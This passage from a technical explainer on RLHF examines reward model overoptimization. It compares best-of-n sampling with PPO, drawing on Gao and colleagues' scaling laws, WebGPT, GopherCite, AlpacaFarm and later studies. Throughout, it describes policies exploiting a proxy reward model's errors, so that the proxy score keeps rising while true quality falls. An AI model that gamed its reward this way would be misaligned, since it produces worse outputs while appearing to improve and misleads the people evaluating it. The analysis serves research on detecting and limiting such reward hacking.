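Part of the gap comes from the labelers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard to judge, each labeler would side with the majority view about 84% of the time. Even a selector that always picked the answer most labelers prefer would then win only about 83% of the comparisons. Errors in the reward model would account for the other 15 points. The reward model's true share is probably larger, since labelers should agree more often when one of the two answers really is the best of 64.

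## What happens to true quality as each method optimizes harder?

The gap between the reward model's 98.5% and the labelers' 68% comes from a single setting, best-of-64. If the reward model's errors matter more as n grows, true quality could stop improving or fall at some larger n, and PPO could reach a similar point after enough training. Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as each method optimizes harder, using a gold reward model instead of human labelers.

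### The experiment

The setting was the same as for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion (6B) parameters, served as the gold model. A 1.2B policy, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled the better one, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people.

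Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the labeled pairs for validation and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. PPO ran without a KL penalty, except in the experiments on the penalty. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

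The gold reward first rose along with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The paper includes a sample of the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12M proxy choosing among n answers:

| n | Winning answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
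| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the correct answer at n = 10, but at larger n it selects wrong answers with higher proxy scores. The gold score moves up and down on a single question like this one, and it rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

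### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The reason for the square root is clearest when the base policy's scores follow a bell curve. The best way to raise the average score is then to shift the whole curve upward, and a shift of m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2, so m = √2 × d, or about 1.41d. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain is exactly proportional to d in this case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that a line of this kind is an upper limit for every method, provided very high scores are no more common than on a bell curve. An ideal optimizer with a perfect reward model would therefore follow a roughly straight line against d.

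The measured gold rewards bend away from a straight line, and the bend differs between the two methods:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means the gains fade sooner. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. The PPO formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

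The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gold reward of α² / (4β).

For PPO the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β × exp(α/β − 1).

Take some invented constants: α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for PPO.

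| KL divergence (nats) | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 0.80 at d = 2, which takes 147 samples. PPO reaches its peak of 0.90 at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats.

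By the formulas, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at twice the peak's d, whatever the constants, while PPO keeps 61% of its own. But doubling d takes a far larger increase in n than in PPO training steps. In the example, n would have to rise from 147 to 24 million. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and doubling it takes only about twice as much training.

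### A prediction tested up to n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula by trial and error after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), so it might have fit only those results. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the new gold rewards followed the predicted curve.

The PPO formula passed a weaker test. Constants fitted at low KL divergence predicted the gold reward at higher divergence, but the team had not chosen the formula itself before collecting the high-divergence data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward with either method. Their best attempts underestimated it at high divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward is harder to forecast than the gold reward alone.

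In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the PPO formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

### Why KL divergence cannot rank the two methods

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall only at a much higher divergence. PPO also moved further from the initial model than best-of-n in WebGPT and in the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, without producing better outputs.

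Best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, so changes accumulate, including ones that don't improve the reward. Suppose the base policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to leave only "Sure". That adds 0.69 nats without making any answer better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

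For these reasons, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized. A PPO policy at 12 nats has not necessarily been optimized four times as much as a best-of-n policy at 3 nats. KL divergence works much better as a scale within one method, where it gives smooth curves and consistent peaks.

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods directly optimize. The two methods looked much more alike on this plot. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it reached a higher peak with further optimization. On this evidence, PPO can achieve higher true quality than best-of-n if training stops near that peak.

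### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger proxy models produced higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for one size of reward model from the results for other sizes.

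For PPO, a small reduction in β has a large effect because β is inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 0.90 to 1.55.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that making a reward model larger still helps when it is already larger than the policy. Their reward models are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict, and a 32B model supplied the gold judgments. Among the reward models from 0.6B to 14B that gave a verdict without reasoning, the 14B model produced the best 4B policy.

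The amount of data also mattered. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, and optimizing against them achieved little. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Going over the same 2,000 four times reduced the loss to 0.684 and didn't improve gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave much better gold rewards.

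Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be peculiar to the setup, so 2,000 comparisons may not be a general minimum. WebGPT trained its reward models on about 16,000 comparisons, about eight times as many.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found weak evidence for this. Results from Raychev and colleagues suggest that the rule would not hold across different kinds of reward model. On held-out stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. However, in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning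 judges had a lower peak gold rating than those trained with the other judges. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### How far does a dataset let one optimize?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026 from a simple model. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each question, a random fraction p of all answers is relevant. All information about the rewards comes from M comparisons, and the optimizer may move up to K nats from the base policy.

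The KL budget sets one limit on the average gain in gold reward. By the bell-curve argument above, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K).

The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a new question. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of these. The highest of m draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. With a small correction for questions that have no relevant compared answers, the two limits combine into

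gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This holds for any way of fitting a reward model to the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable base policy, an optimizer can come within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when both budgets are large. Random label errors don't change the form of the result, but it may require more comparisons before it applies.

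To test the formula, they used a 70B gold reward model and proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. A 4B policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

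If the data is the limiting factor, the peak should grow with √(log M). For the 0.6B proxies, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R²), compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The log M curve fitted slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong, but the √(log M) curve predicted the results significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The experiments therefore firmly rule out fast growth with M, but they are less decisive about the exact form of the slow growth.

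Diminishing returns of this kind are severe. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization because the comparisons cannot support any further gain. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should therefore rise by only 2.3 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1 for long answers, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

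This gives the rate at which a budget can grow but not its size, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons could support up to 10.4 nats if every compared answer were relevant to every question, but only up to 3.5 nats if one in 1,000 were relevant, which is barely above the 3.17 nats of best-of-64.

The formula describes the best achievable gain, which levels off when the data runs out. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves comes from the errors of particular proxies, and the formula does not predict its steepness. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers to approximate the tilted policy, and the peaks grew in the same way. They left training a policy with PPO and using human preferences to future work.

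### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model's mistakes noticeably sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M proxy. The 6B policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Results with a 3B proxy were similar.

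Two policy sizes are limited evidence, but Raychev and colleagues saw a stronger effect with four. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, their 8B policy peaked at around step 130 of about 460 and their 4B policy at around step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end. Even so, the 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps instead of KL divergence, so the 8B policy may just have moved further from its starting point with each step.

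Gao and colleagues trained PPO policies with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence gave an equally good policy. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on the training settings. The results fit WebGPT's practice of stopping PPO at a chosen KL budget, since WebGPT used a small penalty.

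### Retraining the reward model along the way

Another way to limit overoptimization is to collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used the PPO formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, every new reward model has the same α and β, and the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

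k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward from a single round. In the invented example, splitting PPO's 4.5 units of distance into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14. That is probably too optimistic, because the formula's slope becomes infinite near zero distance, which allows unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail in that region.

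In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a 7B gold reward model, a 410M policy, and proxy reward models of 70M and 160M parameters. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most variants improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward fell below the base policy's level once divergence exceeded about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence.

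Two of their findings conflict with the assumptions behind the estimate. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, so the reward models improved over time, whereas the estimate assumes that their constants stay the same. Restarting each round from the base policy was most reliable, but the estimate assumes that each round continues from the last. Policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover when training continued from them.

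### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

All these curves measure quality by a model's score. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the wrong answer, the pothole, higher (0.55) than the sponge (0.48). Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is this kind of mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also notes that the gold and proxy models may make correlated errors, since all of them are versions of GPT-3. An optimizer could exploit a shared error without lowering the gold reward, in which case the curves would understate the damage. The paper mentions visually similar results in the WebGPT environment, but its published experiments all use the InstructGPT setting.

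Experiments with human judges confirm that true quality can rise and then fall. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people preferred a PPO policy's answers after 79 training steps to those of the initial model. By step 158, quality had dropped sharply, even though the proxy reward was still rising. With only two checkpoints, the experiment shows a decline but cannot test the shape of the curve.

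A synthetic judge can also be too consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained and evaluated models with preferences from three sources: people, a varied and deliberately noisy set of simulated annotators, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. Individual human labels differed from the majority view 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the single GPT-4 annotator. Overoptimization appeared with the human and the noisy simulated preferences, but not with the single GPT-4 annotator. Noise cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, perhaps because their proxies were smaller than the gold model. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between the methods. With the single GPT-4 annotator, best-of-1024 appeared much better than PPO, but the human evaluations strongly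 contradicted this.

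## Why did best-of-n beat PPO, and has the result held up?

Nakano and colleagues offered four possible reasons for best-of-64's lead over PPO. Best-of-64 makes many attempts at each question, it can judge each attempt after seeing the browsing results, its answers resemble the ones the reward model was trained on, and it has no training settings to tune. They ran no experiments to separate these reasons. Later comparisons of the two methods help test them, especially the comparisons that PPO won. Later work also adds two explanations, one about KL divergence and one about how widely a reward model's scores are spread.

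### Later comparisons

The closest repeat of the WebGPT result came from GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search, reads the results and writes an answer with a supporting quotation. The base policy had 280 billion parameters, and the team trained a 7B reward model on about 33,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning they used A2C, an older policy gradient algorithm without PPO's clipping. Three raters judged each answer, and the table gives the share of answers that a majority found both plausible and supported by the quotation.

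| Question set | Base policy, one answer | RL policy, one answer | Best-of-64 from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (115 short factual questions) | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| ELI5 (121 requests for explanations) | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% |

Best-of-64 gained about twice as much as reinforcement learning (RL) on ELI5 and almost three times as much on Natural Questions. The ELI5 result is weaker. If the samples are independent, the 90% range for best-of-64's lead over the RL policy is about 1 to 22 points. The setup suited best-of-n because the team stopped supervised fine-tuning after only 60 steps, partly to preserve the variety of the model's answers.

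Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found the same order on a task without searching. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-16 did better than PPO, which did better than the supervised model that both started from. The order also held for news articles, which the fine-tuning data did not include.

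All three methods did worse on news. Best-of-16's performance dropped as much as the supervised model's, although the reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and human labelers also agree less on this dataset. Kirk and colleagues infer that the whole drop came from the policy that writes the candidates. Best-of-n can generalize well when the reward model does, but it can only choose among the summaries that the base policy writes.

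They also measured variety and found that PPO's summaries of any one post were much more alike than the supervised model's, both in wording and in meaning. Across different posts, PPO's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, while best-of-16's were about as varied as the supervised model's or more so. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO, so the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of variety. Raising the KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post.

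PPO beat best-of-n at following general instructions. In *AlpacaFarm*, human labelers preferred the PPO policy's answers to reference answers 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the supervised model. With simulated annotators, the figures were 47% and 37%. Best-of-n came second to PPO among the methods that learned from comparisons. Kirk and colleagues then tested AlpacaFarm's released models with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat best-of-16 on all three of their instruction sets, and its quality fell much less than the supervised model's on the hardest set, where each instruction contained several steps. The two PPO wins rely on largely the same trained models, so they are closer to one result than to two independent ones.

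*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides a rougher comparison. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52B Anthropic model that used best-of-n and clearly preferred each increase in n, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. Anthropic's PPO-trained assistants seemed to perform about as well as best-of-64, or better. Bai and colleagues call this a very rough judgment because the best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings.

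These comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. In the most relevant recent test, a 2026 Apple study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n also beat PPO, but the study measured how efficiently each method raised a score rather than which answers people preferred.

Best-of-n's win over reinforcement learning has therefore held up for answering questions with sources and for summarization, but not for following general instructions, and probably not for Anthropic's assistant. A good explanation of the WebGPT result should also be consistent with the cases where PPO won.

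### More attempts per question

If best-of-64 leads because it gets more attempts, its lead should shrink as n falls and disappear when both methods get the same number of attempts. WebGPT's results fit both predictions. By the earlier estimate, best-of-4 would only equal PPO, and PPO was ahead when each policy gave a single answer.

Extra attempts help only if the reward model can identify the good ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is statistically and computationally optimal when performance is measured by win rate, whichever policy supplies the opposing answers. WebGPT's headline comparisons also used win rates. The guarantee includes a term for the reward model's errors in comparing pairs, so best-of-n can still select answers that score well because of those errors.

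Best-of-n takes a lot of compute. PPO's 18 iterations covered about 1.2 million commands and pieces of text. Suppose an episode contains 50 of these, and training on an episode takes ten times as much compute as generating it. Best-of-64 generates 63 more episodes per question than PPO, so its extra compute would match the entire PPO run after roughly 4,000 questions. Kirk and colleagues say that this compute requirement generally keeps best-of-n out of practical use. Lambert, writing later, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply extra compute to a query.

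Having more attempts is the best supported of the four reasons for the WebGPT result. It accounts for most of the difference between 68% and 58%, but it doesn't explain why PPO gained so little from training. More attempts also don't guarantee a win, since best-of-16 lost to PPO on instructions even though PPO had only one attempt.

### Hindsight over browsing

A browsing policy must choose a search query before the results are available, so even a well-trained policy will sometimes open a useless page. With best-of-n, some of the 64 episodes will probably find better pages than others, and the reward model scores the answers after the browsing is over. Best-of-n should therefore have a larger advantage on tasks where luck plays a large part than on tasks where the model just reads a text and writes.

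One could test this by fixing the quotations and choosing only among 64 answers written from them. Nakano and colleagues don't report such a test, but they found that the answering phase explained slightly more of the variance in reward than the browsing phase, despite having far fewer steps. If roughly half the variance came from answering, fixing the quotations would reduce the standard deviation of scores to about 71% of its original size (the square root of one half). Best-of-64's gain would then fall from 0.75 to about 0.53 in log-odds, which corresponds to a 63% preference over the base policy, still higher than PPO's 58%.

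Judging browsing sessions in hindsight probably added to best-of-64's gain in WebGPT, but best-of-n also beat reinforcement learning on tasks without browsing. GopherCite does not choose its own searches, and Kirk and colleagues' summarizers were given the whole text.

### The answers the reward model learned from

WebGPT's reward model learned mainly from answers by the base policy and by best-of-n. PPO can move the policy towards answers unlike any that the labelers compared, and the reward model may overrate them. If this hurt PPO, the reward model should overrate PPO's answers more than best-of-n's, and also training the reward model on comparisons of PPO's answers should improve PPO.

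The evidence on overrating within WebGPT is indirect. Nakano and colleagues trusted their validation reward model to judge best-of-n but not PPO. This fits the explanation, but they don't report how far off the model's predictions were after PPO.

Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran PPO against one of the two. Both models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so PPO had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. This test would not detect errors that both models shared.

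They also trained two reward models on different data, each with about 44,000 comparisons. The first learned from comparisons of answers by the starting model. The second learned from a mixture, with about a third each from the starting model, best-of-n (usually with n = 16) and earlier PPO policies. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the PPO policy trained against the second reward model. The same approach may explain why Anthropic's assistants kept up with best-of-64, since the team collected new comparisons on its latest policies and retrained the reward model roughly once a week.

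However, Bai and colleagues didn't run best-of-n with both reward models. The mixed data contained more high-quality answers, and a reward model that distinguishes such answers better should help best-of-n too. The experiment shows that the data matters for PPO, but it doesn't show that the data matters more for PPO than for best-of-n.

In other cases PPO did well despite the same imbalance. AlpacaFarm's reward model was trained on comparisons of the supervised model's outputs, and PPO still beat best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, the base policy generated all the answers in the training comparisons, yet PPO reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. A one-sided dataset therefore does not by itself prevent PPO from winning, although it may limit how far PPO can optimize the reward before quality falls.

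Some of this disadvantage would remain even with a balanced dataset. Best-of-n returns only answers that the base policy wrote, so a reward model trained on base answers always scores answers similar to its training data. PPO changes the policy, so new comparisons can become outdated as training continues. This explanation for PPO's weaker result is plausible and well supported by later work, but WebGPT does not measure how much it mattered there.

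### Settings to tune

PPO has many settings, and a poor choice can ruin a training run. Nakano and colleagues found that the size of the weight updates mattered most and that most of the other settings needed no tuning. They also used human evaluations sparingly. Their PPO policy may therefore have performed well below what PPO can achieve. If so, a better-tuned run would narrow the gap with best-of-n.

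Best-of-n also requires choosing settings such as n and the sampling temperature, but trying another n takes no new training, and a bad choice is far easier to correct than with PPO.

Tuning could explain why PPO lost on summarization but won on instructions. Kirk and colleagues trained the summarization policy themselves, while for instructions they used a policy that the AlpacaFarm team had trained. They did not investigate the reversal, but they note that the two tasks are very different and that the training procedures were not identical. Either difference could be responsible.

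Anthropic's results show how easily the effects of tuning can be confused with those of other changes. Its later PPO assistants had both newer data and better training settings than its earlier ones, so Bai and colleagues ran the controlled comparison of datasets. They found that the new data helped on its own, but they did not measure how much the better settings had contributed.

In the Apple study, PPO was less efficient than best-of-n even after a wide search for good settings, which suggests that tuning alone would not make PPO as efficient. Poor tuning may still have made PPO look worse than it is in WebGPT, for which nobody has published a more thorough search.

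### 3.2 nats against 12

Best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the base policy. WebGPT's 175B PPO run ended about 12 nats away, almost four times as far, but gained less than half as much in log-odds. Best-of-4 should roughly match PPO's gain while moving at most 0.64 nats, about a nineteenth as far as PPO did.

An ideal optimizer could achieve much more with 12 nats than PPO did. If scores follow a bell curve, 12 nats are enough to raise the average score by √24, or 4.9 standard deviations. The winner of 64 draws is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and human labelers preferred it by 0.75 in log-odds, or about 0.32 per standard deviation. At that rate, 12 nats should add about 1.6 in log-odds, enough for people to prefer the optimized answers about 83% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reward model stays equally reliable at much higher scores,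 but PPO's 58% is far below it.

Much of PPO's movement therefore probably did little to improve the answers. The reward model gave one score to a whole WebGPT episode, which could contain up to 100 browsing actions before the answer. If an episode scores well, PPO tends to make many of its actions more likely, including ones that didn't affect the result. These errors should average out over many episodes, but each batch contains a limited number, so some errors remain and accumulate from one update to the next. Best-of-n selects a complete episode, which doesn't require determining which actions produced the score.

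Both the Apple study and Gao and colleagues found the same inefficiency. It is less clear that the extra KL divergence caused PPO's lower quality, since a change of wording can add divergence without making the answers worse. Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, which they thought might be unnecessary, and reported that the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. If their policies came anywhere near that limit, they did so without falling behind best-of-64. For much of training, reward also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as it would with an ideal optimizer, though not necessarily with the same slope.

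WebGPT also does not show that a shorter PPO run would have been better. When Nakano and colleagues compared KL budgets, no smaller budget beat 12 nats. This is weak evidence that 12 nats was not much too large, because they tried too few budgets to be sure.

Extra movement can do harm when it takes the policy to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, so training data matters here too. The KL figures are good evidence that PPO used the reward inefficiently, but they do not show how much of its shortfall came from that inefficiency and how much from errors in the reward.

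### Reward models that barely separate likely answers

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still work poorly for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policy gradient methods, which include PPO. The problem arises when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

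Consider again the question of how to train crows to bring gifts. This time, treat the four earlier scores as the answers' true quality, and add a fifth answer, pure gibberish, that the base policy writes about once in a million attempts. Two invented reward models score the five answers as follows:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Compressed model | Spread-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
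| B: feed them daily at one spot | 25% | 1.4 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| D: peanuts every morning | 25% | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| A: leave some food outside | 25% | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| C: crows cannot learn this | 25% | −0.5 | 0.47 | −0.5 |
| E: gibberish | one in a million | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The compressed model orders all ten pairs correctly, while the spread-out model makes one mistake, placing A above D. Both have a wide range of scores, but almost all of the compressed model's range separates gibberish from everything else.

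Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. With four samples, the compressed model selects answers with an average true quality of 1.20, while the spread-out model's mistake reduces the average to 1.06. No reward model could beat the compressed one here, because it always selects the best answer among the samples. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any policy and any n.

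Policy gradients depend on the size of the differences. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes that answer more likely. The gradient changes each number in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the average score).

For answer B, this is 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with the compressed model and 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25 with the spread-out model. The true quality of the policy's answers depends on the combined changes to all the numbers. At the start of training, it rises about 27 times as fast with the spread-out model, despite that model's mistake. The gibberish has almost no effect because the policy almost never writes it.

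A larger step size would speed up learning on this question, but the same step size normally applies to every question and may be too large for questions whose scores are well separated. Some algorithms rescale the scores of each question's sampled answers to a standard spread, which would remove the disadvantage in this example.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to improve the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The bound applies to language models in general, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

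A second theorem covers simpler policies like the one in the example, which have a separate number for each answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes learning fast because it scores one good answer far above all the others. Learning with the second reward model takes time at most proportional to one over the good answer's starting probability, so the theorem guarantees fast learning only if the base policy already writes that answer reasonably often.

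The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a separate reward model's score as true quality. The team compressed the differences between answers' true scores while keeping their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.11. The reward models trained in the usual way had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Training against them still raised true quality faster than training against the compressed model. For the first couple of epochs, training against one of them even worked better than training against the true score.

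Accuracy still mattered when training ran long enough, because policies trained against less accurate reward models stopped improving in true quality sooner and could get worse. After one epoch, the average of accuracy and reward variance predicted the improvement in true quality better (correlation 0.94) than reward variance alone (0.83).

In these runs, Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a simpler policy gradient algorithm, instead of PPO. They did not compare the trained policies with best-of-n in the experiments, so only their proofs support their claim that the two methods differ.

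In another set of experiments, they trained several language models against the same four public reward models. No reward model was best for all of them, because one that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. Whether best-of-n or PPO does better could therefore depend on the base policy, even with the same reward model and task. This might partly explain the mixed results on summarization and instruction following, but Kirk and colleagues did not measure reward variance.

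Nakano and colleagues do not report it for WebGPT either, but the earlier figure of 0.32 in log-odds per standard deviation gives a rough idea. If the reward model's scores were well calibrated, two random answers from the base policy would typically differ by about 0.36 points, which means a predicted chance of only 59% that the higher-scoring one is preferred. With differences that small, PPO would have had a weak signal to learn from over its 18 iterations, while best-of-64 could still pick the highest-scoring answer. But a real reward model with such small differences will also rank some answers in the wrong order, which hurts best-of-n too.

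## Can reinforcement learning be combined with best-of-n, or replace it?

One can also train a policy with PPO and then use best-of-n to pick from its answers. In WebGPT, this combination was hardly better than best-of-n alone. Some later researchers train a policy whose answers are worth sampling many times, while others train a policy to imitate best-of-n so that it needs only one sample.

### Why PPO added little to best-of-n

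One of the two reasons Nakano and colleagues suggest is that both methods optimize the same reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates a confident tone. PPO makes most answers sound confident, and best-of-n then picks the most confident of them, which compounds the error.

The other reason is that PPO lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. A policy that chooses evenly among 100 answers has an entropy of log 100, or 4.6 nats, while one that always gives the same answer has zero. Choosing the best of 64 answers gains little if they are nearly identical.

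A policy can therefore be better on average and still lose once n is large. We estimated earlier that the log-odds of preference rise by 0.32 per standard deviation of the base policy's scores, so PPO's 58% preference corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation. Suppose that PPO also halved the spread of the scores (an invented figure) and that scores follow a bell curve. The table gives the expected top score, in standard deviations of the base policy's scores.

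| n | Base policy | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

The base policy overtakes the PPO policy at about n = 28. At n = 64, a 43% drop in PPO's spread would erase its lead, but at n = 4 the spread would have to fall by 97%. Yet PPO also added little to the best-of-4 answers of WebGPT's 760M model. Unless PPO's lead was much smaller for that model, lower entropy cannot fully explain this result, and the shared reward model probably mattered too.

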